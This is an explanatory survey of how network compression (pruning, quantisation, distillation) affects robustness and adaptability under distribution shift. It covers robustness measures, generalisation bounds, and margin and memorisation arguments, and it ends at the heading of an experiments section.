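# Does pruning or compressing neural networks reduce their robustness and adaptability under distribution shift?

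## Compression methods, distribution shift and how robustness is measured

Compression reduces the memory or computation a trained neural network needs. Pruning removes some of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Quantisation stores the weights in fewer bits, and distillation trains a smaller network to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. Engineers use these methods to fit models onto phones and to cut the cost of running large ones, and they usually judge the result by accuracy on a test set from the same distribution as the training data. By that measure, compression can appear to do almost no harm. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) cut AlexNet, an early image classifier, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million without losing accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes.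 They also cut VGG-16, a larger classifier, from 138 million weights to 10.3 million without losing accuracy.

A neural network can lose 90% of its weights and keep its test accuracy. The removed weights may have done nothing, or they may have mattered only for inputs too rare in the test set to noticeably affect accuracy. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) raised the second possibility. It matters in practice because deployed models regularly encounter data that differs from their training data, which is called distribution shift. Whether compressed models are less robust to this shift depends a good deal on the compression method, what it removed, how the data changed, and how robustness is measured.

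### Pruning

A pruning method needs a score for each weight and a rule for which weights to compare. The oldest common score is magnitude, $|W_{ij}|$, where $W_{ij}$ connects input $j$ of a layer to output $i$. The method ranks the weights by magnitude within each layer, or across the whole network, and sets the lowest-ranked ones to zero. Sparsity is the fraction of weights removed, so 90% sparsity leaves one weight in ten.

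Magnitude pruning is based only on a weight's size, but a weight's contribution to the output also depends on its input. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* with a neuron that has two inputs, $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. For example, if $w_1 = 0.1$, $w_2 = 0.5$, $x_1 = 50$ and $x_2 = 1$, magnitude pruning removes $w_1$ and changes the output by 5, whereas removing $w_2$ would have changed it by only 0.5. Such imbalances are common in large language models. Above roughly 6 billion parameters, a few of their internal features take values about 100 times larger than the rest, and the models' predictions depend heavily on these features.

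The remedy of Sun and colleagues, Wanda (short for pruning by weights and activations), multiplies the two quantities:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

Here $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the Euclidean norm of input feature $j$ over all the tokens in a small sample of text. This sample is the calibration data, which helps decide how to prune or quantise a finished model without training it on that data. Sun and colleagues used 128 sequences from C4, a corpus of web text. Wanda prunes the layers in order. It scores each layer's weights using activations from the already pruned layers before it, then removes the same share of the weights feeding each output. In language models, comparing weights output by output worked better than comparing them across a whole layer, but it had no such advantage in image classifiers.

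At 50% sparsity, the choice of pruning score mattered a lot. LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, averaged 60.0% on seven tasks before pruning, 46.9% after magnitude pruning and 54.2% after Wanda. The 65-billion-parameter model averaged 67.0% before pruning and 66.7% after Wanda. These results date from 2023. *Wanda++* (2025) has since added gradient information to the score and a light round of optimisation within each region of the network. The basic formula is still used, and *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), on compressing a Polish language model, rates Wanda as competitive with SparseGPT, which needs more computation and also adjusts the weights it keeps.

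Wanda's scoring formula could harm performance under distribution shift. If feature $j$ stays near zero throughout the calibration text but becomes large on another kind of input, Wanda gives the feature's weights low scores and removes them, and testing on the calibration text would not reveal the loss. Magnitude pruning avoids this problem because it uses no calibration data, but its cruder score does more damage overall. Experiments are needed to determine how often the problem arises in practice.

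Wanda is a one-shot method that prunes once and leaves the remaining weights unchanged. Han and colleagues used the older approach of training, pruning and then retraining so that the remaining weights can compensate. In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) repeat the pruning and retraining, each time removing a fixed percentage of the remaining weights and retraining for as many passes over the data as the original training took. At 20% per cycle, ten cycles leave about 11% of the weights. Hooker and colleagues instead prune gradually during a single training run. In their version, a weight that has been set to zero still receives updates, so it can return if it was removed by mistake. Retraining is much less likely to restore a network's behaviour on kinds of input that are missing from the training data.

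The pattern of the zeros matters as well as their number. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in the network. This does the least damage, but the zeros are scattered, so ordinary hardware takes nearly as long to multiply the matrix as it did before pruning. Structured pruning removes whole channels, attention heads or layers, leaving a smaller dense network that runs faster on any hardware. One simple version for image classifiers adds up the absolute weights in each filter (a small pattern detector that slides across the image) and removes the filters with the lowest totals. N:M sparsity is a compromise between the two that allows at most N non-zero weights in every group of M consecutive weights. Nvidia's chips can use the 2:4 pattern directly to speed up computation.

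Networks pruned in different patterns can have the same sparsity but different accuracy. When Wanda removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B, mean zero-shot accuracy was 54.2% with unstructured pruning, 52.8% with a 4:8 pattern and 48.5% with a 2:4 pattern. A claim about "50% sparsity" therefore needs to specify the pattern.

### Quantisation

Networks usually train with 16 or 32 bits per weight. Quantisation replaces each weight with the nearest point on a coarse grid and stores only the grid position. In the symmetric 4-bit case the positions are the integers from −7 to 7, and a scale $s$ stretches them to cover the largest weight in the group:

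$$s = \frac{\max|w|}{7}, \qquad q = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{s}\right), -7, 7\right), \qquad \hat{w} = s \cdot q$$

For the weights 0.82, −0.31 and 0.05, the scale is 0.82 / 7 ≈ 0.117. Dividing by it gives 7, −2.65 and 0.43, which round to 7, −3 and 0, so the network computes with 0.82, −0.35 and 0. The largest weight is unchanged, the middle one is off by 0.04, and the smallest becomes 0, which shows how coarse quantisation also prunes some small weights.

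Outliers make this worse. If the first weight were 8.2 instead of 0.82, the scale would grow tenfold and the other two weights would round to zero. Most schemes therefore give each row or small block of weights its own scale.

A network's weights are fixed once training ends, so their range is known, but the range of its activations, the intermediate values it computes from each input, depends on the input. A scheme that also quantises activations can set their scales by running a calibration sample through the model. Hooker and colleagues used the first 100 training examples for the strictest of their 8-bit versions. Here again, the calibration data may not represent later inputs. If the top of the range is set at 6 and an unusual input produces an activation of 9, that activation is recorded as 6.

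Post-training quantisation applies these steps to a finished model, with no further training. Quantisation-aware training includes rounding in the training loop, so that the weights settle at values where rounding does the least damage. Rounding is a step function with a slope of zero almost everywhere, so its gradient would give the training algorithm no signal. The standard solution is to round in the forward pass and compute gradients in the backward pass as if no rounding had taken place.

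### Distillation

A pruned or quantised model inherits its weights from the original. A distilled one, the student, may share nothing with its teacher except the outputs it learned to imitate. The loss that most later work builds on comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean in 2015, and it depends on a number $T$ called the temperature. A classifier produces a raw score $z_i$ for each class and turns the scores into probabilities:

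$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Say the teacher's scores for a photograph are 5 for cat, 2 for lynx and 0 for lorry. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6%, and the student learns little beyond "cat". At $T = 4$ they become 57%, 27% and 16%. The ranking of the wrong answers is now large enough to learn from, and it carries information that the bare label lacks, namely that this cat looks more like a lynx than like a lorry. The student minimises a weighted sum:

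$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\, p^{S}(1)\big) + \lambda\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{\mathrm{teacher}}(T)\,\Vert\, p^{S}(T)\big)$$

The cross-entropy term CE measures how far the student's predictions $p^S$ are from the true label $y$. The Kullback–Leibler term KL measures how far the student's softened probabilities are from the teacher's, and $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Higher temperatures shrink the gradients of the KL term by a factor of about $T^2$, so the term is multiplied by $T^2$ to restore their scale. For a language model, the classes are the possible next tokens, and the sum runs over every position in the text.

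Distillation trains the student to match the teacher only on the inputs in its training set, so two students with equal test accuracy may behave quite differently on other inputs. Distillation can also be combined with other compression methods. *Bielik-Minitron-7B*, for example, pairs it with structured pruning.

### What can shift

Researchers use "distribution shift" for quite different kinds of change. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) draws the most useful distinction, between synthetic shifts, where software alters existing test images, and natural shifts, where unmodified images come from a different source.

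Synthetic corruption is the easiest kind of distribution shift to produce and by far the most common in studies of compression. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions, such as Gaussian noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, to the ImageNet validation images at five severities each. CIFAR-10-C applies similar corruptions to CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. Both benchmarks measure average performance over corruptions that are not designed to fool a particular model. Adversarial robustness is a separate subject that concerns the worst small change an attacker could find.

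Image corruption tests are convenient because every altered image has a clean original for comparison. But Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts at most weakly predicted robustness to natural ones. A pruned model that does badly on ImageNet-C will therefore not necessarily do badly on new photographs.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new photographs to build two test sets, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2. They repeated the procedures behind CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as closely as they could, with the same image sources and labelling instructions, but accuracy still fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.1 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNetV2.

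*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a harsher collection of 7,500 unmodified photographs that ResNet-50, a standard classifier, got wrong. The filtering kept only 80 of 81,413 dragonfly pictures. Because of this selection, an ordinary ResNet-50 scores close to zero on the set, which affects how to interpret tests of pruned ResNet-50s on it.

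In a domain shift, the data come from a different setting. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) includes satellite images from later years than the training set, wildlife photographs from camera traps in new places, and tissue slides from a hospital whose staining and imaging differ from those in the training data. Rare subgroups, by contrast, are already in the original distribution, but in small numbers, so a large loss of accuracy on them is easy to miss. If a group makes up 1% of a test set and a compressed model loses 40 points on it, overall accuracy drops by only 0.4 points. New tasks differ from these other shifts because the model can be adapted to them, whether by fine-tuning it on fresh data, putting worked examples in its prompt or adjusting it in use. Adaptability is how much the model improves as a result.

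Language models are trained on so much of the web that it is often unclear whether a benchmark lies outside their training data. The shift that researchers can identify is often a mismatch between the test data and the calibration data used in compression.

### Measures of robustness

The apparent effect of pruning on robustness depends on how robustness is measured. Suppose a dense model scores 76% on clean data and 40% on shifted data, and after pruning it scores 74% and 34%. Its accuracy on shifted data has fallen by 6 points, while the gap between its clean and shifted accuracy has grown by 4 points.

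| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute loss on shifted data | 40 − 34 | 6 points |
| Relative loss on shifted data | 6 / 40 | 15% |
| Rise in excess error | (74 − 34) − (76 − 40) | 4 points |
| Distance from the line, at 1.5 shifted points per clean point | 34 − (40 − 1.5 × 2) | −3 points |

The absolute loss is what a user of the model would experience. The relative loss is the absolute loss divided by the original score, and the retention rate is one minus the relative loss, here 85%. Taori and colleagues use "relative robustness" to mean a difference in points, while Hooker and colleagues report relative changes as ratios, so "relative" has different meanings in the two papers.

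Excess error is a model's error on shifted data minus its error on clean data. The dense model's excess error is 36 points and the pruned model's is 40. Liebenwein and colleagues use this increase to separate the extra harm pruning does under shift from the harm it does on all data. They also define "prune potential", the highest sparsity at which the pruned model's loss stays within a set margin of the dense model's.

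Subtracting the clean loss assumes that a model which loses one point of accuracy on clean data should also lose one point on shifted data. But Recht and colleagues compared many classifiers' accuracy on the original and new test sets and found a nearly linear relationship, with a slope of 1.69 on CIFAR-10 and 1.11 on ImageNet. A slope above one means that any model with lower clean accuracy, pruned or not, tends to have more excess error.

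Effective robustness takes this into account. Taori and colleagues fit a curve $\beta$ to ordinary models, predicting accuracy on the shifted set from accuracy on the standard one, and define

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is clean accuracy and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ shifted accuracy. In the invented case the dense model sits on the line and the slope is 1.5, so losing 2 clean points should cost 3 shifted ones. The pruned model should score 37% and scores 34%. Of its 4-point rise in excess error, then, 1 point is what any weaker model would show and 3 are peculiar to the pruned one. Had it scored 37%, its absolute loss would still be 3 points and its excess error would still have risen, yet its effective robustness would be exactly zero. The slope does real work here. With 1.11 in place of 1.5 the shortfall is 3.8 points, and with 1.69 it is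 2.6.

The measures can disagree even more on real data. When Hooker and colleagues pruned ResNet-50 models to 90% sparsity, accuracy on ImageNet-A fell from 0.89% to 0.36%, a loss of about half a point, or 60% in relative terms. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet fell by 4.1 points, so excess error went down, and by that measure pruning seems to have made the models more robust. A strict comparison would use only ImageNet-A's 200 classes for both datasets. But a model that starts at 0.89% has less than a point to lose, so any larger loss on clean data will shrink the gap. Effective robustness is little help here because the relation between ImageNet and ImageNet-A accuracy bends sharply at ResNet-50's accuracy. Taori and colleagues found that weaker models scored near chance on ImageNet-A, while stronger ones improved steeply.

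For dense models too, the result depends on how robustness is measured. Hendrycks and Dietterich average the errors on ImageNet-C relative to AlexNet's, and by this "mean corruption error" ResNet-50 is clearly better, at 76.7 against 100. When they first subtract each model's clean error, robustness seems to have declined slightly from AlexNet to ResNet, because ResNet starts with a lower clean error and its error rises more on corrupted images.

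The line is reliable on many shifts. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to deep networks, and the fit between clean and shifted accuracy reached an $R^2$ of 0.995 on CIFAR-10.1 and 0.996 on ImageNetV2. The fit is best on a probit scale, which stretches the ends of the range, so a step from 50% to 60% counts the same as one from 90% to about 94%. A fixed ratio of shifted points lost to clean points lost is therefore only a local approximation, good for small losses.

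On other shifts, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy under shift are not linearly related. For the tissue slides, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% on the new one. The linear relation also fails for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10-C. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, later showed that noisy data together with irrelevant input features can make the relation negative, so that models with higher accuracy on clean data do worse under shift.

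Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) also applied this test to pruned models in *Models Out Of Line*. They fitted a separate line for each network architecture because architectures responded differently to the same pruning method. Clean accuracy often predicted shifted accuracy well, but not for pixelation, Gaussian noise or impulse noise. Compression studies commonly use noise corruptions, and effective robustness figures for these depend heavily on a baseline that fits poorly.

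Effective robustness also doesn't measure how accurate a model is under shift. On a set of video frames, classifiers trained to resist adversarial attack scored 6.7 points above the line on average, but the ResNet-50s among them were 8.5 points less accurate under shift than ordinary ResNet-50s. A compressed model could likewise score above the line and still be the wrong one to deploy. Taori and colleagues say a useful intervention should improve both effective robustness and accuracy under shift, which seems right.

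### The choice of comparison

The figures so far compare a compressed model with its own original, which is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to compress a working model. When the original doesn't fit on the device, the relevant comparison is with a small dense model trained from scratch. A compressed model may be less robust than its original and still more robust than the small one. Hooker and colleagues observed that compact dense models had not been competitive on test accuracy, which is why researchers train large models and then compress them.

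In 2023 results from Sun and colleagues, whether a pruned language model outperformed a dense model of about the same size depended on the sparsity pattern. LLaMA-65B with half its weights removed in no particular pattern averaged 66.7% on standard tasks, compared with 65.4% for the dense 30B model. With the 2:4 pattern, its average fell to 62.8%, below the dense model's. These rankings may not hold on shifted data.

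Choosing between compression methods calls for comparing them at equal size, which has to be defined carefully. Removing half the weights of a 16-bit model saves about as much memory as storing all of them in 8 bits, minus the space needed to record which weights remain. Removing weights may not make the model faster, however, if the hardware cannot skip the zeros.

Retraining also complicates comparisons, because a network pruned and retrained ten times by Liebenwein and colleagues' method has had eleven times the training of its parent. A dense model with the same extra training would be a cleaner control. Chance affects the results too, since two dense networks trained from different random starting points disagree on some individual inputs. Hooker and colleagues trained 30 models at each level of pruning for this reason, and Liebenwein and colleagues repeated each experiment three times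 and included a separately trained dense network. Even with 10,000 test images, the 95% confidence interval around a single accuracy figure is about one percentage point either way, which is a sizeable part of many of the effects being measured.

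## What theory predicts

Theory gives reasons to expect that compression could either help or hurt performance on new data. If a network still works after losing most of its weights, it has probably learned a fairly simple rule, and simple rules tend to generalise. But compression also disturbs the network's computations, which may matter most for inputs that were already difficult for the network. Much of the supporting mathematics covers only test data that resemble the training data.

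### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. Simple bounds grow with the number of parameters, so they guarantee nothing for a network with more parameters than training examples. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, avoided this problem by proving a bound for a compressed copy of the network.

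Suppose a trained classifier $f$ has a compressed version $g$, and the two give every class nearly the same score, within $\gamma$, on every training example. If $g$ has $q$ parameters that each take one of $r$ values, and there are $m$ training examples, then with high probability

$$L_0(g) \le \hat{L}_\gamma(f) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{q \log r}{m}}\right)$$

Here $L_0(g)$ is the probability that $g$ misclassifies a new example, and $\hat{L}_\gamma(f)$ is the share of training examples on which $f$ does not score the correct class more than $\gamma$ above every other class. Pruning lowers $q$ and quantisation lowers $r$, so both tighten the guarantee.

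The guarantee is still weak for most real networks. The last term would have fallen from about 12 to about 4 for the AlexNet that Han and colleagues pruned, assuming 16 possible values per weight, 1.2 million training images and a hidden constant of one. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative in both cases.

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) obtained the first meaningful bound on a network's error on new ImageNet images in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*. They count the bits needed to store the compressed network, then subtract a correction for the noise its weights can tolerate. On MNIST (handwritten digits), they pruned 98.5% of a small network's weights and stored the rest in 4 bits, which guaranteed an error below 46%. On ImageNet, their bound was 96.5%, compared with an error of 99.9% for random guessing and about 40% for the pruned network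 itself. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) lowered the MNIST bound to 11.55% and the ImageNet bound to 94.1%.

The theorem of Arora and colleagues covers only the compressed network. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) extended the result to the original network.

These bounds do not limit the error under distribution shift, because the training and fresh examples come from the same distribution. If every training photograph shows a street by day, a pruned classifier could satisfy the bound and still fail on every street at night. The compression condition has the same limitation, since $f$ and $g$ need to agree only on the training examples. The bounds therefore give no reason to think a compressed network is more or less robust to shift than the original.

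### Compression as a change to the weights

Pruning and quantisation both move the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta + \delta$. If the move is small, a second-order Taylor expansion approximates the new loss:

$$L(\theta + \delta) \approx L(\theta) + g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

The gradient $g$ is the slope of the loss at $\theta$, and the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, describes the loss's curvature. Training usually ends where the gradient on the training data is close to zero, so any increase in loss on those data from pruning or compression comes mostly from curvature.

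Removing a single weight $w$ with curvature $h$ raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$. Magnitude pruning ignores curvature, so it would remove a weight of 0.1 with curvature 100, which raises the loss by 0.5, before a weight of 0.5 with curvature 1, which raises it by only 0.125. For quantisation with a grid spacing of $s$, rounding errors spread evenly between $-s/2$ and $s/2$ have variance $s^2/12$. If they are independent, the expected rise in loss is $s^2/24$ times the sum of the weights' curvatures. Each bit removed roughly doubles $s$, so it should roughly quadruple the rise in loss.

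Training doesn't bring the gradient of the loss on shifted data to zero, so the slope of that loss can also affect how much damage compression does. Suppose compression moves the weights a distance of 0.1 in a direction with curvature 10. The training loss rises by 0.05. If the loss on shifted data has the same curvature and a slope of 0.5 in that direction, it rises by 0.10, twice as much. If the slope is −0.5, the effects of slope and curvature cancel, and the loss doesn't rise. If the direction of the weight change is unrelated to the gradient on shifted data, the slope's effect averages out to zero, leaving only the effect of curvature.

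Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, used this expansion to explain why pruning harms some groups in a dataset more than others. For a group $a$ with gradient $g_a$ and Hessian $H_a$, the rise in loss $R(a)$ satisfies

$$R(a) \le \lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda(H_a)\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + O(\lVert\delta\rVert^3)$$

where $\lambda(H_a)$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. Pruning makes the same change $\delta$ for everyone, so the differences between groups have to come from their gradients and curvature.

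Small groups tend to have larger average gradients because the gradients of all the examples sum to zero at the end of training. If one group has 900 examples and the other 100, the small group's average gradient must be nine times as large as the large group's and point the opposite way. Curvature depends partly on how uncertain the model is. In a two-class problem, the upper limit on curvature includes the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives one class. This factor is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, so groups near the decision boundary are more exposed to harm from pruning or compression.

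Tran and colleagues tested this explanation on UTKFace, a set of face photographs, with a ResNet-18 that classified ethnicity. The group labelled White made up 42% of the data, and its accuracy held steady under pruning and rose at the highest sparsities. The group labelled Others, which made up 7%, had lower accuracy and larger gradients to begin with, and its accuracy fell sharply when the network was pruned.

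The theory is less conclusive than this result suggests. The inequality gives only an upper limit, and a group with a higher limit will not necessarily lose more. The argument about group size works cleanly for two groups, but UTKFace has five, whose gradients can cancel in other ways. If a network fits every training example almost perfectly, the training gradients of every group are close to zero, and only curvature can distinguish the groups. At 90% sparsity, $\delta$ may also be too large for the expansion to be accurate.

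Another of their experiments fits less well. They compared a small ethnicity classifier's accuracy across age groups. The gap between the best and worst groups was 17.9 points at 30% sparsity but only 13.4 points at 90%. Training the pruned network to equalise the groups' losses cut the gap at 90% sparsity to 5 points, but overall accuracy fell from 55.9% to 47.2%. These gaps include inequalities the dense model already had. *Balancing Act* (2023) better isolates the effect of pruning by comparing how much each group's accuracy changes from the dense model to the pruned one.

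The inequality holds for any dataset, including one the network never trained on. Gradients are often larger on unfamiliar data, so the limit on the damage is often higher.

### Margins and changed answers

Compression can raise a model's loss without changing its answer. In a two-class problem, the answer changes only if compression reverses the order of the two class scores. The gap between these scores is called the margin.

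Suppose compression adds normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5 to the margin. An input with margin 2 is four standard deviations from the boundary, and its answer flips with probability about 0.00003. An input with margin 0.5 is one standard deviation away, and its answer flips with probability about 0.16, about 5,000 times as likely.

Distribution shift tends to lower margins, so the same noise changes more answers. In the invented example below, close calls have a margin of 0.5 and all other inputs have a margin of 2. Accuracy on the close calls stays at 75% in one shifted dataset and falls to 55% in the other.

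| | Familiar data | Shifted, close calls 75% right | Shifted, close calls 55% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of close calls | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Answers changed | 1.6% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Accuracy lost | 0.8 points | 3.2 points | 0.6 points |

Both shifts quadruple the number of changed answers, but in the last column the model loses less accuracy than it does on familiar data. This is because wrong answers near the boundary also change, and with two classes they become right. When the answers near the boundary are almost evenly split between right and wrong, the gains nearly cancel the losses. With more than two classes, a wrong answer can also change to another wrong one.

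Arora and colleagues show that a linear classifier with margin $\gamma$ can keep its answers with on the order of $1/\gamma^2$ non-zero weights. Halving the margin quadruples this number, so a level of sparsity that preserves answers on familiar inputs may be too high for shifted inputs with smaller margins.

The calculation also assumes that the noise stays the same under shift. An experiment by Arora and colleagues gives some reason to expect the noise to be small on ordinary data. When they injected noise into one layer of a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, its relative effect shrank rapidly in the layers above. But the noise could grow on shifted data if the calibration data were unrepresentative. If its standard deviation doubled to 1, an input with margin 2 would flip with probability 0.023, about 700 times as often as before. Such an increase could matter far more than the lower margins.

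### Memory for rare examples

A network may use some of its capacity to memorise unusual cases. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory that this memorisation is necessary when data have a long tail, meaning that many kinds of input are each rare but together make up a sizeable share. For example, a photograph of an unusual boat may be the only one from which the network can learn to recognise similar boats. The network cannot reliably distinguish this photograph from a mislabelled one during training, so it has to memorise both.

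They define the memorisation of a training example $(x_i, y_i)$ as

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \mid i \text{ in training}] - \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \mid i \text{ left out}]$$

where $h$ is the trained network and the probabilities are over repeated training runs. If networks classify a picture correctly 90% of the time when they have trained on it and 20% when they haven't, its score is 0.7. Feldman and Zhang estimated the scores for ImageNet by training 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the data. About 32% of the images scored at least 0.3. Leaving those images out of training cost about 3.4 points of test accuracy, compared with 2.6 points for a random set of the same size.

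They also looked for memorised training images that raised the chance of classifying a particular test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. They found such training images for 1,462 test images, or 2.92% of the test set. For 1,298 of those test images, only one training image had an effect this large.

If compression erased these memories, a loss of 15 points on 2.92% of the test images would lower overall accuracy by only 0.4 points. If similar images made up 30% of the data in use, the same loss would lower it by 4.5 points. Erasing the memories would therefore do more harm under shifts that make rare kinds of input common. It would do no harm on inputs that resemble nothing in the training set, because the memories would not have helped with those.

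Unlike Feldman and Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compressed their networks. They trained 56-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 after replacing some or all of the labels with random ones, which a network can fit only by memorising them. All the networks kept almost all their training accuracy at 50% sparsity, even when every label was random. At higher sparsities, the networks with more random labels lost training accuracy faster. Moderate pruning can evidently leave memorised examples intact, while heavier pruning damages them before it damages more general patterns. Some of that loss may be harmless, since remembering a mislabelled picture seldom helps a network classify other pictures.

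### Small networks that are robust

There is also a theoretical case that small networks can be robust. *A Winning Hand* (Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2021) builds on proofs that, for any trained network, a large enough network with random weights contains a subnetwork that closely approximates it. Pruning can in principle find this subnetwork without training any weights.

In the version for binary weights, the target is a dense network of depth $\ell$ and width $w$ that is already accurate and robust. A random binary network of depth $2\ell$ and width

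$$O\!\left(\frac{\ell w^{3/2}}{\varepsilon} + \ell w \log\frac{\ell w}{\eta}\right)$$

contains a subnetwork that approximates the target to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1 - \eta$. The approximation holds across the whole allowed input space, which makes it much stronger than agreement on the training examples. If no class score moves by more than $\varepsilon$, every answer with a margin above $2\varepsilon$ stays the same on shifted data too.

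The theorem assumes a starting network much wider than the target. For a target of depth 10 and width 100, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first term alone gives a width of about 100,000 if the constant is one. The theorem also shows only that the subnetwork exists, and ordinary pruning may not find it. Diffenderfer and colleagues found compact, robust networks in experiments that started with networks no larger than the dense model, but only with some pruning methods. They say it is unclear why the methods differed.

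They also prove that robustness can change under shift by at most the Wasserstein distance between the training and test distributions, which is roughly how far one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other. Robustness here means the average distance from a corrupted input to the nearest one the classifier gets wrong. More training data from the same source does not remove this limit. The limit is the same for every classifier, so it cannot show whether a pruned network is more robust than a dense one.

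### Sensitive directions

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, give a theoretical reason to expect some compressible networks to be easier to attack. They study networks whose layers depend on a few dominant neurons or directions. Engineers can remove the rest of such a layer with little loss, but the dominant parts strongly amplify some changes to the input.

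A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 100 singular values, which are the factors by which it stretches inputs along 100 perpendicular directions. Suppose one layer has singular values that are all 1, while a second has four that are 5 and the rest 0. The squares add up to 100 in both cases, so the weights have the same overall size, but the second layer is much easier to compress. An attacker who can change the input by a distance of 1 can change the first layer's output by 1 and the second layer's by 5. Such effects can multiply from layer to layer, though by less if the sensitive directions of successive layers do not line up. Barsbey and colleagues use this amplification to derive an upper limit on the extra loss an attacker can cause.

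Experiments by Barsbey and colleagues support the account. In a network with two hidden layers, the theoretical limit had a correlation of 0.947 with the measured loss of robustness. Networks trained to be more compressible were also easier to attack, even with adversarial training, a standard defence. The weakness carried over to new tasks. When they took ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100, froze everything except a new final layer and trained that layer on CIFAR-10, the more compressible networks were again less robust to attack.

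Most of these comparisons are between unpruned networks that differ in compressibility. When Barsbey and colleagues pruned their networks, the one trained for compressibility never matched the unpruned ordinary network, but at high sparsity it kept more of its accuracy than the pruned ordinary network, both with and without attacks. Earlier studies had reached conflicting conclusions about how sparsity affects adversarial robustness, and some found that it helped.

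Adversarial perturbations are chosen to do harm, so these results may not carry over to natural shift. A random change of length 1 has a root-mean-square effect of 1 on both layers in the example. The second, compressible layer can even handle random noise better. Arora and colleagues measure a layer's sensitivity as the squared size of the noise in its output divided by that of the signal. For an input along one of the most stretched directions, this ratio is 100 in the first layer and 4 in the second. Fog or a new camera is neither random noise nor an attack, and its effect depends on whether it changes the input along the sensitive directions.

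### Students and their teachers

The expansion in $\delta$ doesn't apply to distillation, because a student's weights need not be anywhere near its teacher's. Li and He (2026), in *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation*, instead compare the processes that produce the two models. Each model has a generalisation gap, its expected loss on fresh data minus its loss on its own training set. The student's gap satisfies

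$$\mathrm{gen}_S \le \mathrm{gen}_T + \sigma\sqrt{2K_n}$$

where $\mathrm{gen}_T$ is the teacher's gap, $\sigma$ measures how much that gap varies between training runs, and $K_n$ measures how far the student's training data and resulting model differ from the teacher's. In a simplified linear case, a student with too little capacity incurs a penalty that more data does not remove.

Part of $K_n$ is called "dataset shift", but the term refers to replacing the true labels with the teacher's. The inputs stay the same and the fresh data still come from the original distribution, so this bound, like the earlier generalisation bounds, does not cover a change in the test distribution.

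A student can also imitate its teacher very well and still do badly. In *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, Hara and Hino (2026) study a mathematical model of a task that depends on a factor missing from the teacher. As this factor gets stronger, the student's true error rises while the difference between student and teacher stays exactly the same. The inputs do not shift in this model either, but the result is a reason to test students against correct answers as well as their teachers.

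### Predictions that experiments can test

The margin argument gives the most direct test. Researchers can measure the compression noise on familiar data and the dense model's margins on shifted data, then predict how many answers compression will change there. If many more change than predicted, the noise is probably larger on shifted data, in which case calibrating on more varied data should reduce the damage.

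The loss expansion predicts that compression tends to raise the loss most for the groups with the largest gradients and curvature beforehand, and that each bit removed raises it about four times as much as the last while the changes remain small. If compression erases what a network has memorised, performance should fall most on rare examples. It should also fall less on MNIST than on ImageNet, because Feldman and Zhang found that memorisation matters much less on MNIST. The work on sensitive directions predicts that making a network easier to prune by whole neurons weakens it more against attacks than against random noise.

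Diffenderfer and colleagues report that some pruned networks have higher effective robustness than their dense originals, and they list the cause as an open question. The theorem they use shows how a small network could match a robust dense one, but not why it would do better.

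## Experiments on pruned image classifiers

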